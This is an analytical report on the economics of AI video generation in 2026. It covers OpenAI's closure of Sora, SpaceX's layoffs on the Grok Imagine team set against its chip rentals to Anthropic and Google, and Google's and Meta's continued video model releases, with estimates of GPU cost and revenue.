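The evidence that Sora lost money is fairly strong, but the amount is less certain. Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, called its economics unsustainable, and the Journal's source put the loss at about $1 million a day.

Sora's reported $1 million a day was small next to OpenAI's losses. In the third quarter of 2026, the company reportedly took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). At that rate, Sora would have added about $92 million to the quarter's loss, or less than 1%. The share was probably somewhat larger when OpenAI closed Sora, because the company was smaller then. But investors were still willing to fund large losses. OpenAI's funding round had passed $120 billion by the time of the closure, according to a Verge article excerpted in *OpenAI shuts down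 Sora video generator* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). In November, the company reportedly raised $11 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

Closing Sora also wouldn't have saved the cost of its chips if OpenAI kept them for other work. OpenAI would have lost Sora's revenue and gained whatever the new work earned, so the closure made financial sense only if the new work was worth more. The financial case for closing Sora therefore rests on opportunity cost, even if every figure for its losses is right.

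If the whole $1 million a day went on GPUs at just under $2 an hour, Sora was using about 21,000 of them around the clock. The number would be lower if part of the money went on staff or moderation. Cancelling the new model's training run would have freed additional GPUs. OpenAI hasn't published its own count or what the same chips earned after it moved them, so the claim that they were worth more elsewhere depends mostly on what people inside the company have said.

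Of the three claims, the decline in users has the best outside evidence, because several tracking firms saw it. Most users made clips for free, so when they left, Sora's losses shrank and it needed fewer chips. But their departure also weakened the hope that Sora would become a huge social network and make money later, which was the reason for putting up with the losses.

That decline is hard to reconcile with Altman's view that Sora could have been a good business. He may have been thinking of film studios and advertisers, who would pay for every clip, rather than the people who used the app.

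### Would a coding agent earn more from the same chip?

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. If a customer asks Codex to fix a bug, it may read some files, change the code, run tests and send any errors back to the model, then repeat this until the tests pass. Each round adds to the text the model has to process, so a long task can use a lot of computing.

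雷峰网 argues that Codex had the advantage because customers can share its GPU time more easily. While one customer's tests run on ordinary processors, the GPU can serve another customer. An agent that runs for an hour may need a GPU for only part of that time.

Agents, like chats, can also share a GPU while the model is writing. In a method called continuous batching, the software fills any free place in the batch after each token, without waiting for the longest answer to finish. Agents can also reuse earlier work. For example, an agent may have already processed 100,000 tokens of code and instructions when a test adds 3,000 tokens of error messages. If the earlier results are still in the key-value cache, the model has to process only the new tokens.

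A video clip offers fewer such chances, because every denoising step changes the whole clip.

This explains how OpenAI could serve many coding customers with one chip, but it doesn't show that a chip running coding agents does more useful work than one making video, which has little idle time to fill. The comparison also leaves out methods that reuse results between denoising steps, and an agent's saved work takes up GPU memory while the agent waits for its tests.

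The more important difference is probably what customers pay. The table shows the revenue OpenAI would have received per GPU-hour from ten-second clips made with the ordinary Sora 2, based on the previous section's two estimates of chip time.

| How the customer paid | If a clip took 13 minutes | If a clip took 40 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| API, $1 a clip | $4.60 | $1.50 |
| Extra clips in the app, 40 cents before Apple's commission | $1.85 | $0.60 |
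| Free allowance | $0 | $0 |

Chips rented for just under $2 an hour. At that rate, only developers' payments could have covered the cost of the chips, and only if clips took much less than 40 minutes to generate. Nearly all the clips people made in the app were free or came with a ChatGPT subscription.

The 14-billion-parameter language model in the earlier example writes about 14 million tokens an hour when it serves 32 people on one H100. At 33 cents per million tokens, it would match the best figure in the table. OpenAI's coding models are probably far larger. If a model wrote a hundredth as many tokens per chip, the price would have to be $33 per million. Outsiders can't tell how large coding's advantage was without knowing how many tokens OpenAI's chips produce, but even a small advantage would have made coding a better use of the chips than free video.

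### The Disney agreement

OpenAI announced its agreement with Disney in December 2025, after Sora's audience had peaked. The multi-year deal would let Sora users make videos with more than 200 Disney characters, including some from Marvel and Pixar. Disney would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and become a major customer. Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, said the deal gave Disney a part in the growth of AI.

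The agreement mattered to Disney as a precedent because it suggested that AI companies would pay to license famous characters. Jin and Toonkel report that the day before the announcement, Disney sent Google a letter accusing it of infringing Disney's copyrights "on a massive scale".

In February 2026, Iger told investors that short Sora videos would soon appear on the streaming service Disney+. Disney was also talking with OpenAI about using ChatGPT throughout the company. OpenAI had begun testing a version of Sora for businesses, which Disney expected to introduce as early as that spring. Selected Disney executives would use it for work ranging from marketing campaigns to special effects, and OpenAI would not have access to the results.

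Many Disney executives learned that Sora was closing less than an hour before OpenAI announced it on Tuesday, 24 March. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* cites reports that teams from the two companies met on Monday about a joint project, and that Disney's team learned of the closure half an hour after the meeting. Both accounts could be true if the people at the meeting found out on Monday and the other executives on Tuesday. Either way, Disney had almost no time to plan for the closure.

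Disney never paid the $1 billion. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands, and a few days later Jin and Toonkel described Disney's relationship with OpenAI as effectively dormant. Disney said publicly that it respected OpenAI's decision to leave video generation and would keep working with other AI platforms. Under Iger's successor, Josh D'Amaro, Disney was already talking to more than a dozen possible partners about other AI tools. Altman said OpenAI was still trying to find something it could do with Disney.

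The lost $1 billion investment would have covered Sora's losses, at $1 million a day, for almost three years. But it was less than 1% of what OpenAI was raising at the time, and Disney would have received shares in return. By disappointing Disney, OpenAI may have given up something worth more than the investment, because Disney had been about to become the kind of paying business customer that OpenAI said it wanted.

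### Copyright, the brand and the share sale

In Sora's first weeks, users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. saying he had a dream about a new season of the video game Fortnite, and OpenAI removed his likeness after his estate complained. AP (2026) noted in its report on the closure that the app had alarmed Hollywood and others. Axios points out that closing Sora removed a whole category of copyright and safety risks before the share sale.

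OpenAI's other choices suggest that those risks weren't decisive. It gave developers access to Sora for another six months, and would probably have shut it off sooner if it had decided the product was too dangerous. It kept image generation, which people can also use to copy characters and fake photographs. The Sora team announced new editing tools the week before the closure, and OpenAI published new safety measures a day or two before it. The Disney agreement had offered a way to settle at least some of the copyright disputes by paying for permission.

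Before the app came out, some OpenAI employees worried that a social network designed to keep people watching would make the company look bad, and others doubted that its safeguards would work. OpenAI released the app anyway in September 2025, hoping for a large audience. By March 2026, that hope had faded, and these concerns may have counted for more.

In July 2026, Altman said on the podcast *Relentless* that he had made himself "get addicted to TikTok" to learn from it while OpenAI was building Sora. He deleted the app after scrolling for three hours one Saturday. The headline of *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI killed Sora "for the same reason", but the article's summary attributes the closure to Sora's use of computing. Altman's story about his own habits may show that he had come to dislike such feeds, but it doesn't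 show that he closed Sora because of them.

The share sale better explains the closure, particularly its timing. When OpenAI announced the closure, it was expected to sell shares to the public in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to TheWrap's *RIP Sora*. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, told CNBC that the company had to be "ready to be a public company", as Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?* reports. A company about to sell shares has to persuade investors that its spending will pay off, and contracts with business customers are better evidence of that than an app that is losing users.

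The share sale added to the pressure from the shortage of chips by giving executives a reason to care more about what each chip earned. Without a sale coming, they might have let Sora run for longer in the hope that it recovered. They could also have shown investors a cheaper Sora instead of closing it if they had had plenty of spare chips. Fudan University's *After the Wave* (2026) similarly treats running costs, competition and changing priorities as pressures that worked together.

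### What OpenAI kept

OpenAI dropped every way for customers to make video with its own models: the app, the website, the developer service, the business version and the planned ChatGPT feature. It also cancelled the training run for the model that would have replaced Sora 2.

The research team stayed and turned to world simulation, building models that predict how a scene will change, including in response to someone's actions. A robot could practise a task in such a simulation before trying it in a real kitchen, where mistakes can break things. OpenAI had described world simulation as part of Sora's purpose from the beginning, and in the Sora 2 announcement it called such systems critical for training AI that deeply understands the physical world.

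This research still needs chips, and OpenAI hasn't published how many it set aside. But researchers can decide how many experiments to run, while the cost of a free video app depends on how many clips its users request. Brockman told Kantrowitz that robotics was still partly in the research phase, so it would be some time before OpenAI had to provide computing for large numbers of customers.

### Talks to bring Sora back

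Peebles left OpenAI and founded a video company with Jeffrey Katzenberg, a veteran Hollywood executive, and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. They planned to train their own models and win over filmmakers, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*.

In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was discussing a deal that would let the start-up adapt Sora and sell software or services based on it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, adds that OpenAI would receive a stake of unknown size in the start-up. The two sides hadn't settled whether the start-up would get Sora's weights (its parameters), and neither had commented publicly.

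With the weights, the start-up could run Sora on its own chips and retrain it extensively. AI companies rarely share weights, because anyone with a copy can use the model without relying on its developer. Sharing them with Peebles's company may be less risky, since he already knows how OpenAI built and trained Sora.

The deal could let OpenAI recover some value from a model it had already paid to train. If the start-up supplied the chips, OpenAI would also avoid the expense that had made Sora hard to keep. But a stake in a new company may become worthless. Sora 2 Pro was already well behind the leading video models in March, so a start-up would probably have to spend heavily on improving it to compete with them.

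OpenAI has also found a way to earn money from AI video without generating the video itself. Its September customer story, *Higgsfield AI ships new video features in a day with GPT-6 Astra*, describes a start-up that sells video tools to small businesses and other advertisers. A Higgsfield customer can ask for a hundred variations of a successful advertisement. OpenAI supplies the language model that helps with the work, and Higgsfield has to find the computing for the video elsewhere.

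## Why did SpaceX break up the Grok Imagine team?

SpaceX hasn't publicly explained why it laid off most of the Grok Imagine team. The best-supported explanation is that the company was concentrating on coding tools and on Grok Bot, an AI agent. Its chip rental business probably contributed too, because Anthropic and Google were paying so much to rent SpaceX's chips that it would have been hard to earn as much from video, especially since X users could make clips for free. But no report shows that chips from Grok Imagine went to either customer, and SpaceX hasn't blamed the cost of video.

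### What SpaceX cut and what it kept

The Information and The New York Times both reported about 60 layoffs. QbitAI, a Chinese AI news outlet, reported that SpaceX had cut its whole multimodal team of about 70. (A multimodal model works with pictures, video or sound as well as text.) The two counts may describe the same event, because cutting 60 people from a team of 70 would leave about ten, which fits with the few who stayed to run the tool. TMTPost reported that the tool's future is uncertain without a dedicated team.

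SpaceX had reportedly cut the team's share of computing before the layoffs. Video researchers need chips to test designs and train the next model, so once the team had fewer chips, SpaceX had less reason to employ so many researchers.

SpaceX also advertised a new multimodal job right away. One hire can't replace 60 people, but the vacancy suggests that the company hadn't lost interest in pictures and video altogether. The job may have little to do with generating video, however, because an agent that works on a computer may have to read screenshots, which also takes a multimodal model.

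The closest thing to an official reason is a memo in which SpaceX executive Mike Nicolls referred to "critical business priorities". The phrase could refer to a move into coding, a need to free chips for paying customers, or both.

### What Anthropic and Google pay

SpaceX began renting chips to Anthropic in May 2026. Willison (2026) quotes the description of the arrangement in SpaceX's prospectus. SpaceX could rent some of its computing capacity to other companies and use the rest for its own AI, including Grok 5, which it was then training at its Colossus II site.

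The deal soon grew, according to a comparison of the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In May, Anthropic announced that it would use more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. By 12 June, the agreement covered about 325,000 GPUs at two sites, for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic's October filing for its own share sale puts the later fee at about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, and the total at up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029.

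Google signed its agreement in June. Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026) quotes SpaceX's filing, which lists a fee of $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs and related equipment. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) puts the total at about $30 billion.

The original terms may explain The New York Times's later figure of roughly $800 million a month. If SpaceX didn't deliver all the GPUs by 30 September and missed a one-month grace period, Google could accept fewer and pay proportionally less, according to Asianet Newsable. On those terms, a fee of $800 million would mean SpaceX was about 14,000 GPUs short. But nobody has confirmed a shortfall, and *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) still gave the fee as $920 million on 28 November.

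Anthropic, Google and SpaceX can each end their contracts with 90 days' notice from early 2027. Google can give notice from the start of the year. Anthropic can do so from January on one agreement and from March on the other, so its rent payments could stop in early April and at the end of May. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports that Musk said he had asked for a short deal with Anthropic because "we might need the compute back at some point".

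Because of these terms, SpaceX can't count on receiving the full headline totals. Under the June terms, the two contracts would have brought in about $75 billion if they had run to the end. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported only $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter. The lower figure would make sense if SpaceX counted only the months that customers couldn't cancel.

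SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other customers if Anthropic left, because advanced AI computing was scarce. It had a reason to say this, because it was arguing that its business didn't depend on Anthropic and so it didn't have to file the contracts. But the rise in chip rents that autumn supports the claim. Kowalski also reports Musk saying that Google wants more computing from SpaceX, which supports it too, though Musk also benefits from making his chips sound popular.

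### How much of SpaceX's revenue is rent?

In the second quarter of 2026, revenue in SpaceX's AI segment rose 247% to $2.56 billion. The new rental agreements brought in $1.6 billion, almost nine-tenths of the increase. The other $0.96 billion came from the rest of the segment, including Grok.

By the third quarter, the segment's revenue had reached $7.56 billion, just over half of SpaceX's total of $14.6 billion. One customer, called "Customer B" in SpaceX's report, accounted for 34.5% of the total, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg reported that this was Anthropic, and Cape Fear Advisors found that the amounts in the two companies' filings are consistent with that.

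That leaves about $2.5 billion for the rest of the AI segment. Some of it probably came from Google, which paid a reduced fee while SpaceX was still delivering the chips. SpaceX doesn't report Grok's revenue separately from rentals, so its accounts don't show what Grok Imagine earned or whether it lost money.

The summary of *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts rent from Anthropic and Google at more than half of SpaceX's income. In the third quarter, the whole AI segment brought in more than half, but rent alone did not. Rent could soon pass half too, because at $3.9 billion a month the two customers would pay $11.7 billion a quarter, more than twice what Anthropic paid in the third quarter.

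### Could the rented chips have made video?

SpaceX may have rented out Colossus 1 partly because it had trouble using it. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had delays connecting the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away. The site also had an ageing network and several generations of Nvidia chips.

These are serious problems for training a large model across many chips. The chips constantly exchange results, so a slow connection delays the whole run, and faster chips may have to wait for slower ones.

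Making clips is much less demanding in this respect, because one GPU or a small group can make a clip without any link to distant buildings. So Colossus 1 could have been useful for Grok Imagine even if it was a poor place to train Grok. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic planned to use the chips mainly to answer requests from Claude subscribers, which is inference, as making clips is.

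SpaceX's prospectus described the Anthropic deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity, so at first renting out chips didn't necessarily mean taking them from anyone at SpaceX. By autumn, spare chips were probably harder to find. Anthropic paid an average of about $1.7 billion a month in the third quarter and was due to pay $3.1 billion a month from December. If the fee rose because SpaceX was supplying more chips, the company had to deliver much more capacity in the months around the layoffs. It was also building new data centres, so not all of that capacity had to come from its own teams.

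### Musk's measure: revenue per GPU

Besides telling SpaceX's engineers to focus on revenue per GPU, Musk renamed their group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). He also warned engineers they could lose their jobs for "wasting GPUs", according to the headline of Udinmwen's article.

Under its contract, Google agreed to pay about $8,400 a month for each GPU, or about $100,000 a year. If those engineers used 1,000 similar GPUs, they would have to bring in about $100 million a year to match that.

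Revenue per GPU is a poor measure of research, however, because a new model earns nothing until someone uses it. If Musk had applied the rule strictly, SpaceX would have had to stop training Grok 5 and rent out those chips too. He must also have considered what each project might earn later, and he seems to have expected less from video than from Grok's other uses.

### Rent the chip or make the clip?

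The Google contract can be used to estimate how much rent SpaceX gives up when it makes a clip. The June filing gives both the fee and the number of GPUs, and an average month has 730 hours:

$920 million ÷ 110,000 GPUs ÷ 730 hours ≈ $11.46 per GPU-hour

If the fee fell to $800 million because SpaceX delivered fewer GPUs, the price stayed at $11.46 per GPU-hour. Spreading $800 million over all 110,000 GPUs would give about $9.96 per GPU-hour.

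The same calculation for Anthropic's June terms gives only $5.27. Different chips probably explain much of the gap. The Deep Dive lists H100s, H200s and newer GB200s at Colossus 1. The filing on Google's contract doesn't specify which Nvidia GPUs it covers, but the price suggests recent ones, since it is more than four times October's market rent for an H100 and about a fifth above late November's rent for a B200. Anthropic's rate under the October terms is unknown because the published figures don't include a new GPU count.

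Customers may also pay extra to get chips quickly. Anthropic buys short-term computing when demand outgrows its long-term capacity. This costs more, and Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on it in one quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

SpaceX hasn't published how much chip time a Grok Imagine clip takes, so the table below uses the earlier estimates for other models. Google's chips are assumed to be B200s running 2.27 times as fast as an H100. The last column shows what one chip would earn if it made clips nonstop and SpaceX sold every one at Grok Imagine 1.0's API price of 70 cents for ten seconds.

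| If a ten-second 720p clip needed as much computing as | Time on one newer chip | Rent given up | Sales per GPU-hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion parameters, 4 passes and sparse attention | 48 s | $0.15 | $52 |
| Veo 3.1, estimated | 140 s | $0.44 | $18 |
| **Break-even** | 220 s | $0.70 | $11.46 |
| Seedance 1.5, estimated | 350 s | $1.12 | $7 |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion parameters, public software | 2,660 s | $8.50 | $1 |

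Selling clips earns more than renting out the chip only if each clip takes less than about 220 seconds of chip time. Well-optimised software could stay under that limit, so an efficient video model with enough paying customers could earn more than the rent Google pays.

Artificial Analysis's average of 110 seconds per video puts Grok Imagine 1.0 close to break-even, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the model was above or below it. If the videos were ten seconds long and each used two newer chips for the full 110 seconds, SpaceX gave up 70 cents in chip rent per video, the same as the API price. It would have given up 35 cents with one chip and $2.80 with eight.

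Free clips make the comparison much worse for video. If Imagine were as efficient as Veo 3.1 is estimated to be, SpaceX would have to sell about 63% of its clips at the full API price to earn as much per GPU-hour as Google pays in rent. If it gave away four clips for every one it sold, it would earn only about $3.60 per GPU-hour, less than a third of that rent.

The table leaves out money that Imagine brought in indirectly. People may have subscribed to Grok partly to make more videos, and clips posted on X may have kept users there longer, so that they saw more advertisements. But a video service also needs moderators, engineers and spare chips for busy hours, while Google pays a monthly fee and supplies its own users. Electricity matters less, because a busy chip uses a lot of it whatever work it does.

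### How much could SpaceX have gained?

The cost of the whole service can be roughly estimated from Coignion and colleagues' count of 3.8 billion Grok Imagine clips a year. Their assumptions imply that the average clip across the industry takes about two minutes on an H100. At that rate, Imagine would have kept about 15,000 H100s busy, or 6,600 newer chips. At Google's rate, those 6,600 chips would cost about $55 million a month.

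That is a lot to give up for a tool that many people used for free, but it is only about 1.4% of the $3.9 billion a month that Anthropic and Google would pay together. Renting out all of Imagine's chips would have added little to SpaceX's rental income, unless Imagine was far less efficient than this estimate assumes.

The layoffs also didn't free most of those chips, because users could still make clips and each clip used as much computing as before. If SpaceX mainly wanted to rent out the chips that ran Imagine, it could have closed the tool, or cut the free allowance and kept some researchers to make the model more efficient.

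By laying off the team, SpaceX saved wages and the computing that the researchers used. If the team developed two models a year, each needing as much computing as the earlier estimate for a leading 30-billion-parameter model, it would use about 9 million GPU-hours a year on newer chips. That computing is worth roughly $100 million at Google's rate. If the 60 people cost an average of $1 million each a year, the company saved another $60 million. Together, that is about a third of a percent of what Anthropic and Google would pay in a year.

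The team may have had many more chips than that, since Musk's companies own hundreds of thousands and researchers tend to use what they have. If the team had 10,000 newer GPUs to itself, SpaceX would have been giving up about $1 billion a year in rent, and the layoffs would make much more financial sense. SpaceX hasn't published how many GPUs the team had, and it had reportedly already cut the team's share.

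### Coding came first

The strongest evidence suggests that Imagine's resources went to SpaceX's own products. People familiar with the decision said the company was shifting resources to AI coding tools and Grok Bot, according to TMTPost. Both need chips, so Imagine may have lost computing power to other SpaceX teams and none to Anthropic or Google.

SpaceX had just bought Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, for $60 billion, completing the purchase on 15 August. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) summarises The Information's account of Musk's first meeting with Cursor's staff, which came from five unnamed insiders. In that account, Musk told the staff that he wasn't used to losing, that xAI had fallen behind and that Grok desperately needed to catch up.

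He had good reason to worry about coding. Bloomberg had reported in April, as Pearl notes, that xAI's own staff often used Anthropic's Claude for programming. SpaceX was also renting chips to Anthropic, the company it most needed to catch in coding.

SpaceX had paid $60 billion for Cursor, so it had much more to lose if coding failed than if video did. Coding tools also have obvious customers, because companies already pay programmers to do the same work. OpenAI made a similar choice in March, though SpaceX kept its video tool available.

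Grok Bot could have made chips even scarcer, since agents can use a lot of computing power on a long task. It would also have competed with Imagine for engineers, especially those who knew how to connect a model to X and the Grok app.

SpaceX also faced growing competition in video. Grok Imagine 1.0 started at the top of the rankings, but rivals such as ByteDance kept releasing stronger models. To keep up, SpaceX would have had to train new versions regularly. A weaker model might still have been good enough for people making free clips on X, which may be why SpaceX kept the tool running without most of its developers.

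### Was SpaceX rebuilding the team?

Musk often makes deep cuts and then rebuilds. After buying Twitter in 2022, he laid off about half its staff within roughly a week. According to Pearl, he wrote in March 2026 that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up.

SpaceX also cut or reduced projects other than Grok Imagine. Kitson reports that the company ended an AI tutoring programme and moved staff from a project called Digital Optimus to work on Grok's main functions. Tutoring by text would normally need far less computing than video, so SpaceX seems to have been narrowing its work generally, with the cost of video at most one consideration.

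The new multimodal job fits the idea that SpaceX was replacing its team, but there is little other evidence so far. If SpaceX hires more video researchers over the next few months, the layoffs will look more like a change of staff than a retreat from video. Rebuilding could take a while, because new hires would have to learn how the existing model works with few of its original developers there to help.

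The short rental contracts add to this risk. SpaceX can use its chips for video again soon after a customer leaves, but reassembling a team whose members have moved to other companies is harder. If SpaceX dismissed the researchers because rents were high, it was betting that rents would stay high or that it wouldn't want a leading video model for some time.

### Did the lawsuits play a part?

Grok's image scandal led to legal trouble as well as bad publicity. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January 2026, alleging that Grok had made sexualised pictures of her without her consent. The European Union opened an investigation the same month.

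Such cases make an image and video tool more expensive to run, because the company has to pay lawyers and may owe damages. Renting chips to Google carries far less legal risk.

But the lawsuits probably weren't the main reason for the layoffs. The scandal broke about ten months earlier, and SpaceX left the tool open to users in November. The layoffs don't reduce the company's liability for pictures that Grok has already made. They could make new complaints more likely, because people keep finding ways around safeguards and SpaceX now has fewer specialists to fix the safeguards.

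## Why did Google and Meta keep releasing video models?

Google and Meta could add AI video to businesses they already had, such as advertising, subscriptions and cloud computing, so it didn't have to pay for itself as a separate product. This explanation fits the evidence best, but much of it is inference, because neither company publishes its AI video costs or revenue. Google also limits its costs by strictly capping free clips in at least some of its apps. Meta has tested this approach much less. Its new model, Muse Video, was still a preview in July 2026, so Meta had not yet paid to generate clips with it for a large number of users.

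### From Veo 3.1 to Omni 1.2

Early in 2026, Google's latest video model was Veo 3.1, which makes clips with sound. In a post about its video editor, Vids, Google announced that anyone with a Google account could make 10 Veo clips a month for free. Subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive plan, could make up to 1,000.

Google introduced a second line of video models, Gemini Omni, at its developer conference on 19 May (Digital Applied, 2026). Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes the first version, Omni Flash, as the start of a family that will later produce images and audio too. Users can give it text, pictures or video, then edit the result by conversation. Someone with a video of a violinist can ask for a different setting, then for a view over the player's shoulder. Paying subscribers got Omni in Google's chatbot app, Gemini, and its film-making tool, Flow. YouTube users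 got it free in Shorts, the site's short-video service, and in the YouTube Create app.

Business customers got access to the model later, on 30 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*. Google Cloud promoted the model's price and its ability to put readable text into a video, which is useful for advertisements and training clips.

Google aimed the next version, Omni 1.1 Flash, at professionals. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, published on 27 August, describes a feature that extends a video in ten-second steps, up to 40 seconds in total. The model bases each extension on up to 10 seconds of the existing video, while earlier models used only the last second. Users can also set the first and last frames of a shot, make cheap low-resolution drafts and enlarge the final version to 4K.

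The customers in that announcement include Adobe and Runway, which develop their own video models but also offer Omni to their users. Google can therefore earn money from people who prefer a competitor's editing tools.

Omni 1.2 Flash followed on 5 November, with a lower price and a maximum clip length of 15 seconds, up from 10. It was the third version in less than six months. The pace suggests that Google still had plenty of researchers and chips assigned to video when SpaceX was breaking up its team.

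### How many clips does Google give away?

*Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that access to the new version varied by app. GadgetBond's *Google adds Omni 1.2 Flash to Google Vids* (2026) is the source for the allowance in Vids.

| Where | Who could use Omni 1.2 in November | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | AI Ultra subscribers | Clips of up to 15 seconds |
| Vids | Anyone with a Google account | Three free clips a month, up to 15 seconds each |
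| Flow | Free users too | Some editing features; Google didn't make clear which others were free |
| Gemini API | Developers | About 7 cents a second at 720p |
| Google Cloud console | Businesses | Paid use |

AI Ultra cost $100 or $200 a month in May, depending on the allowance. Subscribers spend credits to make video in Flow. Digital Applied lists 200 credits a month for AI Plus, 1,000 for AI Pro, and 10,000 or 25,000 for the two levels of Ultra.

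The free allowance in Vids is far smaller than Sora's was. Most Sora users could at first make 30 clips a day, or about 9,000 seconds of video a month, while Vids gives free users 45 seconds a month. Even Sora's later allowance of about five clips a day was more than 30 times as large as the one in Vids.

Google also changes its free offers often. In July, it added Omni to Vids for only AI Pro and Ultra subscribers and business customers. Businesses that bought the AI Expanded Access add-on got higher limits (Google, 2026). On 30 July, Google let everyone make ten free videos in the Gemini app, then extended the offer by a week, to 11 August (Android Authority, *Google just extended Gemini Omni's surprisingly generous free offer*, 2026). In late September, it opened Omni in Vids to everyone (McNeal, *Google's Omni video generator is now free to try in Vids*, 2026). Short offers let a company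 attract new users without committing chips to them indefinitely.

The biggest unknown is YouTube, where Google announced free access to Omni in Shorts without giving a limit. Shorts could easily produce more clips than Vids. If the limit is generous, Google's overall approach to free video would look much more like OpenAI's.

### What has Meta released?

Meta announced two models on 7 July but launched only the image model, Muse Image, which went straight into the Meta AI app, Instagram Stories in the US and WhatsApp in some countries. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) called the video model "an early preview" that was "coming soon" to creators and Meta AI, although Fortune (2026) described both models as released.

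Meta's image and video models share the same pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a large amount of data. That should make adding video cheaper, because Meta can use what the image model has learned about faces, objects and light, then teach the video model movement and sound. Meta hasn't said how much this saves.

Muse Video entered in third place on Arena's text-to-video rankings, which are based on people's votes between pairs of results. *余家辉交卷！Meta MSL连发图像/视频模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), places it behind Google's Omni Flash and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. Meta acknowledged that the model is weak at matching sound to picture and at making fast movement physically accurate. Three of the nine video prompts Meta published specify slow motion, including one for a juggler dropping oranges, so the examples may understate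 the problem with fast movement.

QbitAI expected Meta to release Muse Video within a few months. In August, Meta's list of models for developers included a language model, a speech transcription model and Muse Image, but not Muse Video. A wide release remains unconfirmed.

Meta already had a place to show AI video: Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated clips that it opened inside the Meta AI app in September 2025, a few days before OpenAI released the Sora app. Meta's July announcement doesn't mention Vibes. Vibes could still use Muse Video, since Meta planned to bring the model to Meta AI, but the company seemed to present the model more as a tool for creators and businesses than as a reason to visit a separate feed.

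The preview makes Meta weaker evidence than Google that a large company can afford AI video. If 100 million people, a small fraction of those who use Meta's apps, each made one ten-second clip a day, Meta would need about 365,000 H100s running around the clock, assuming its model were as efficient as outsiders estimate Veo 3.1 to be. That is more chips than Anthropic was renting from SpaceX in June. Renting them at October's market rate would cost almost $9 billion a year.

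Each clip may also cost more to make if Muse Video eventually works like Muse Image. Before it delivers a picture, Muse Image can search the web, write code, inspect its draft and start again if large parts are wrong. Meta found that the pictures kept improving as the model used more computing. For a single request, Muse Video could then generate several clips that the user never sees.

### Does owning the chips explain it?

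Google has its own chips, called TPUs, and Meta has large data centres. A company that uses its own chips doesn't pay another company's profit margin on every hour of chip time. If that halved Google's cost per hour, for instance, a ten-second clip that used 24 cents of chip time at market rent would cost Google 12 cents.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, often credits this kind of control. In his Q1 2026 earnings call remarks, he said AI investments and a "full-stack approach", which means developing everything from the chips to the products people use, were driving performance across the business. But he was talking about Google as a whole, and the company hasn't published how much TPU time an Omni clip needs. It's reasonable to infer that TPUs make Google's video cheap, but the company hasn't said so.

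SpaceX is a strong counterexample, because it also owns an enormous number of chips and still cut its video team.

Like SpaceX, Google can rent out its chips. Its cloud business grew 82% in the second quarter, which Pichai (2026) attributed partly to strong demand for AI infrastructure (*Q2 2026 earnings call*). If cloud customers would have paid for the TPU time used to make free clips, those clips have a high opportunity cost, even if Google made the chips cheaply.

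### Google is short of chips too

Google agreed in June to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX, and Elon Musk says Google wants more. This makes it unlikely that Google kept releasing video models because it had spare chips.

Google also reduced access to its Gemini chatbot. From 9 October, people without a subscription could use only Flash-Lite, the lightest of the Gemini language models, according to Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*. Mehta (2026) reported in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* that AI Plus subscribers lost the Pro model. On 1 December, even Ultra subscribers noticed lower usage limits. Some put the cut at 40%, a figure that McNeal (2026), in *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits*, takes from users' own reports. Google appears to have made the change without announcing it.

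The shortage may be mainly of Nvidia GPUs. Many customers have software written for those chips, and moving it to TPUs takes work, so Google could need more GPUs for its cloud business while running Omni on TPUs. Google hasn't said whether this is why it signed the contract.

Even if every chip is scarce, the free clips in Vids probably don't use many. The table assumes that 10 million people make all three clips every month, that each is 720p and lasts 15 seconds, and that Google runs the model on newer GPUs like those it probably rents from SpaceX. A 15-second clip should take a little over twice as long to make as a 10-second one.

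| If Omni needed as much computing as | Newer GPUs in constant use | Share of the 110,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Veo 3.1, estimated | about 3,500 | 3% |
| Seedance 1.5, estimated | about 8,800 | 8% |

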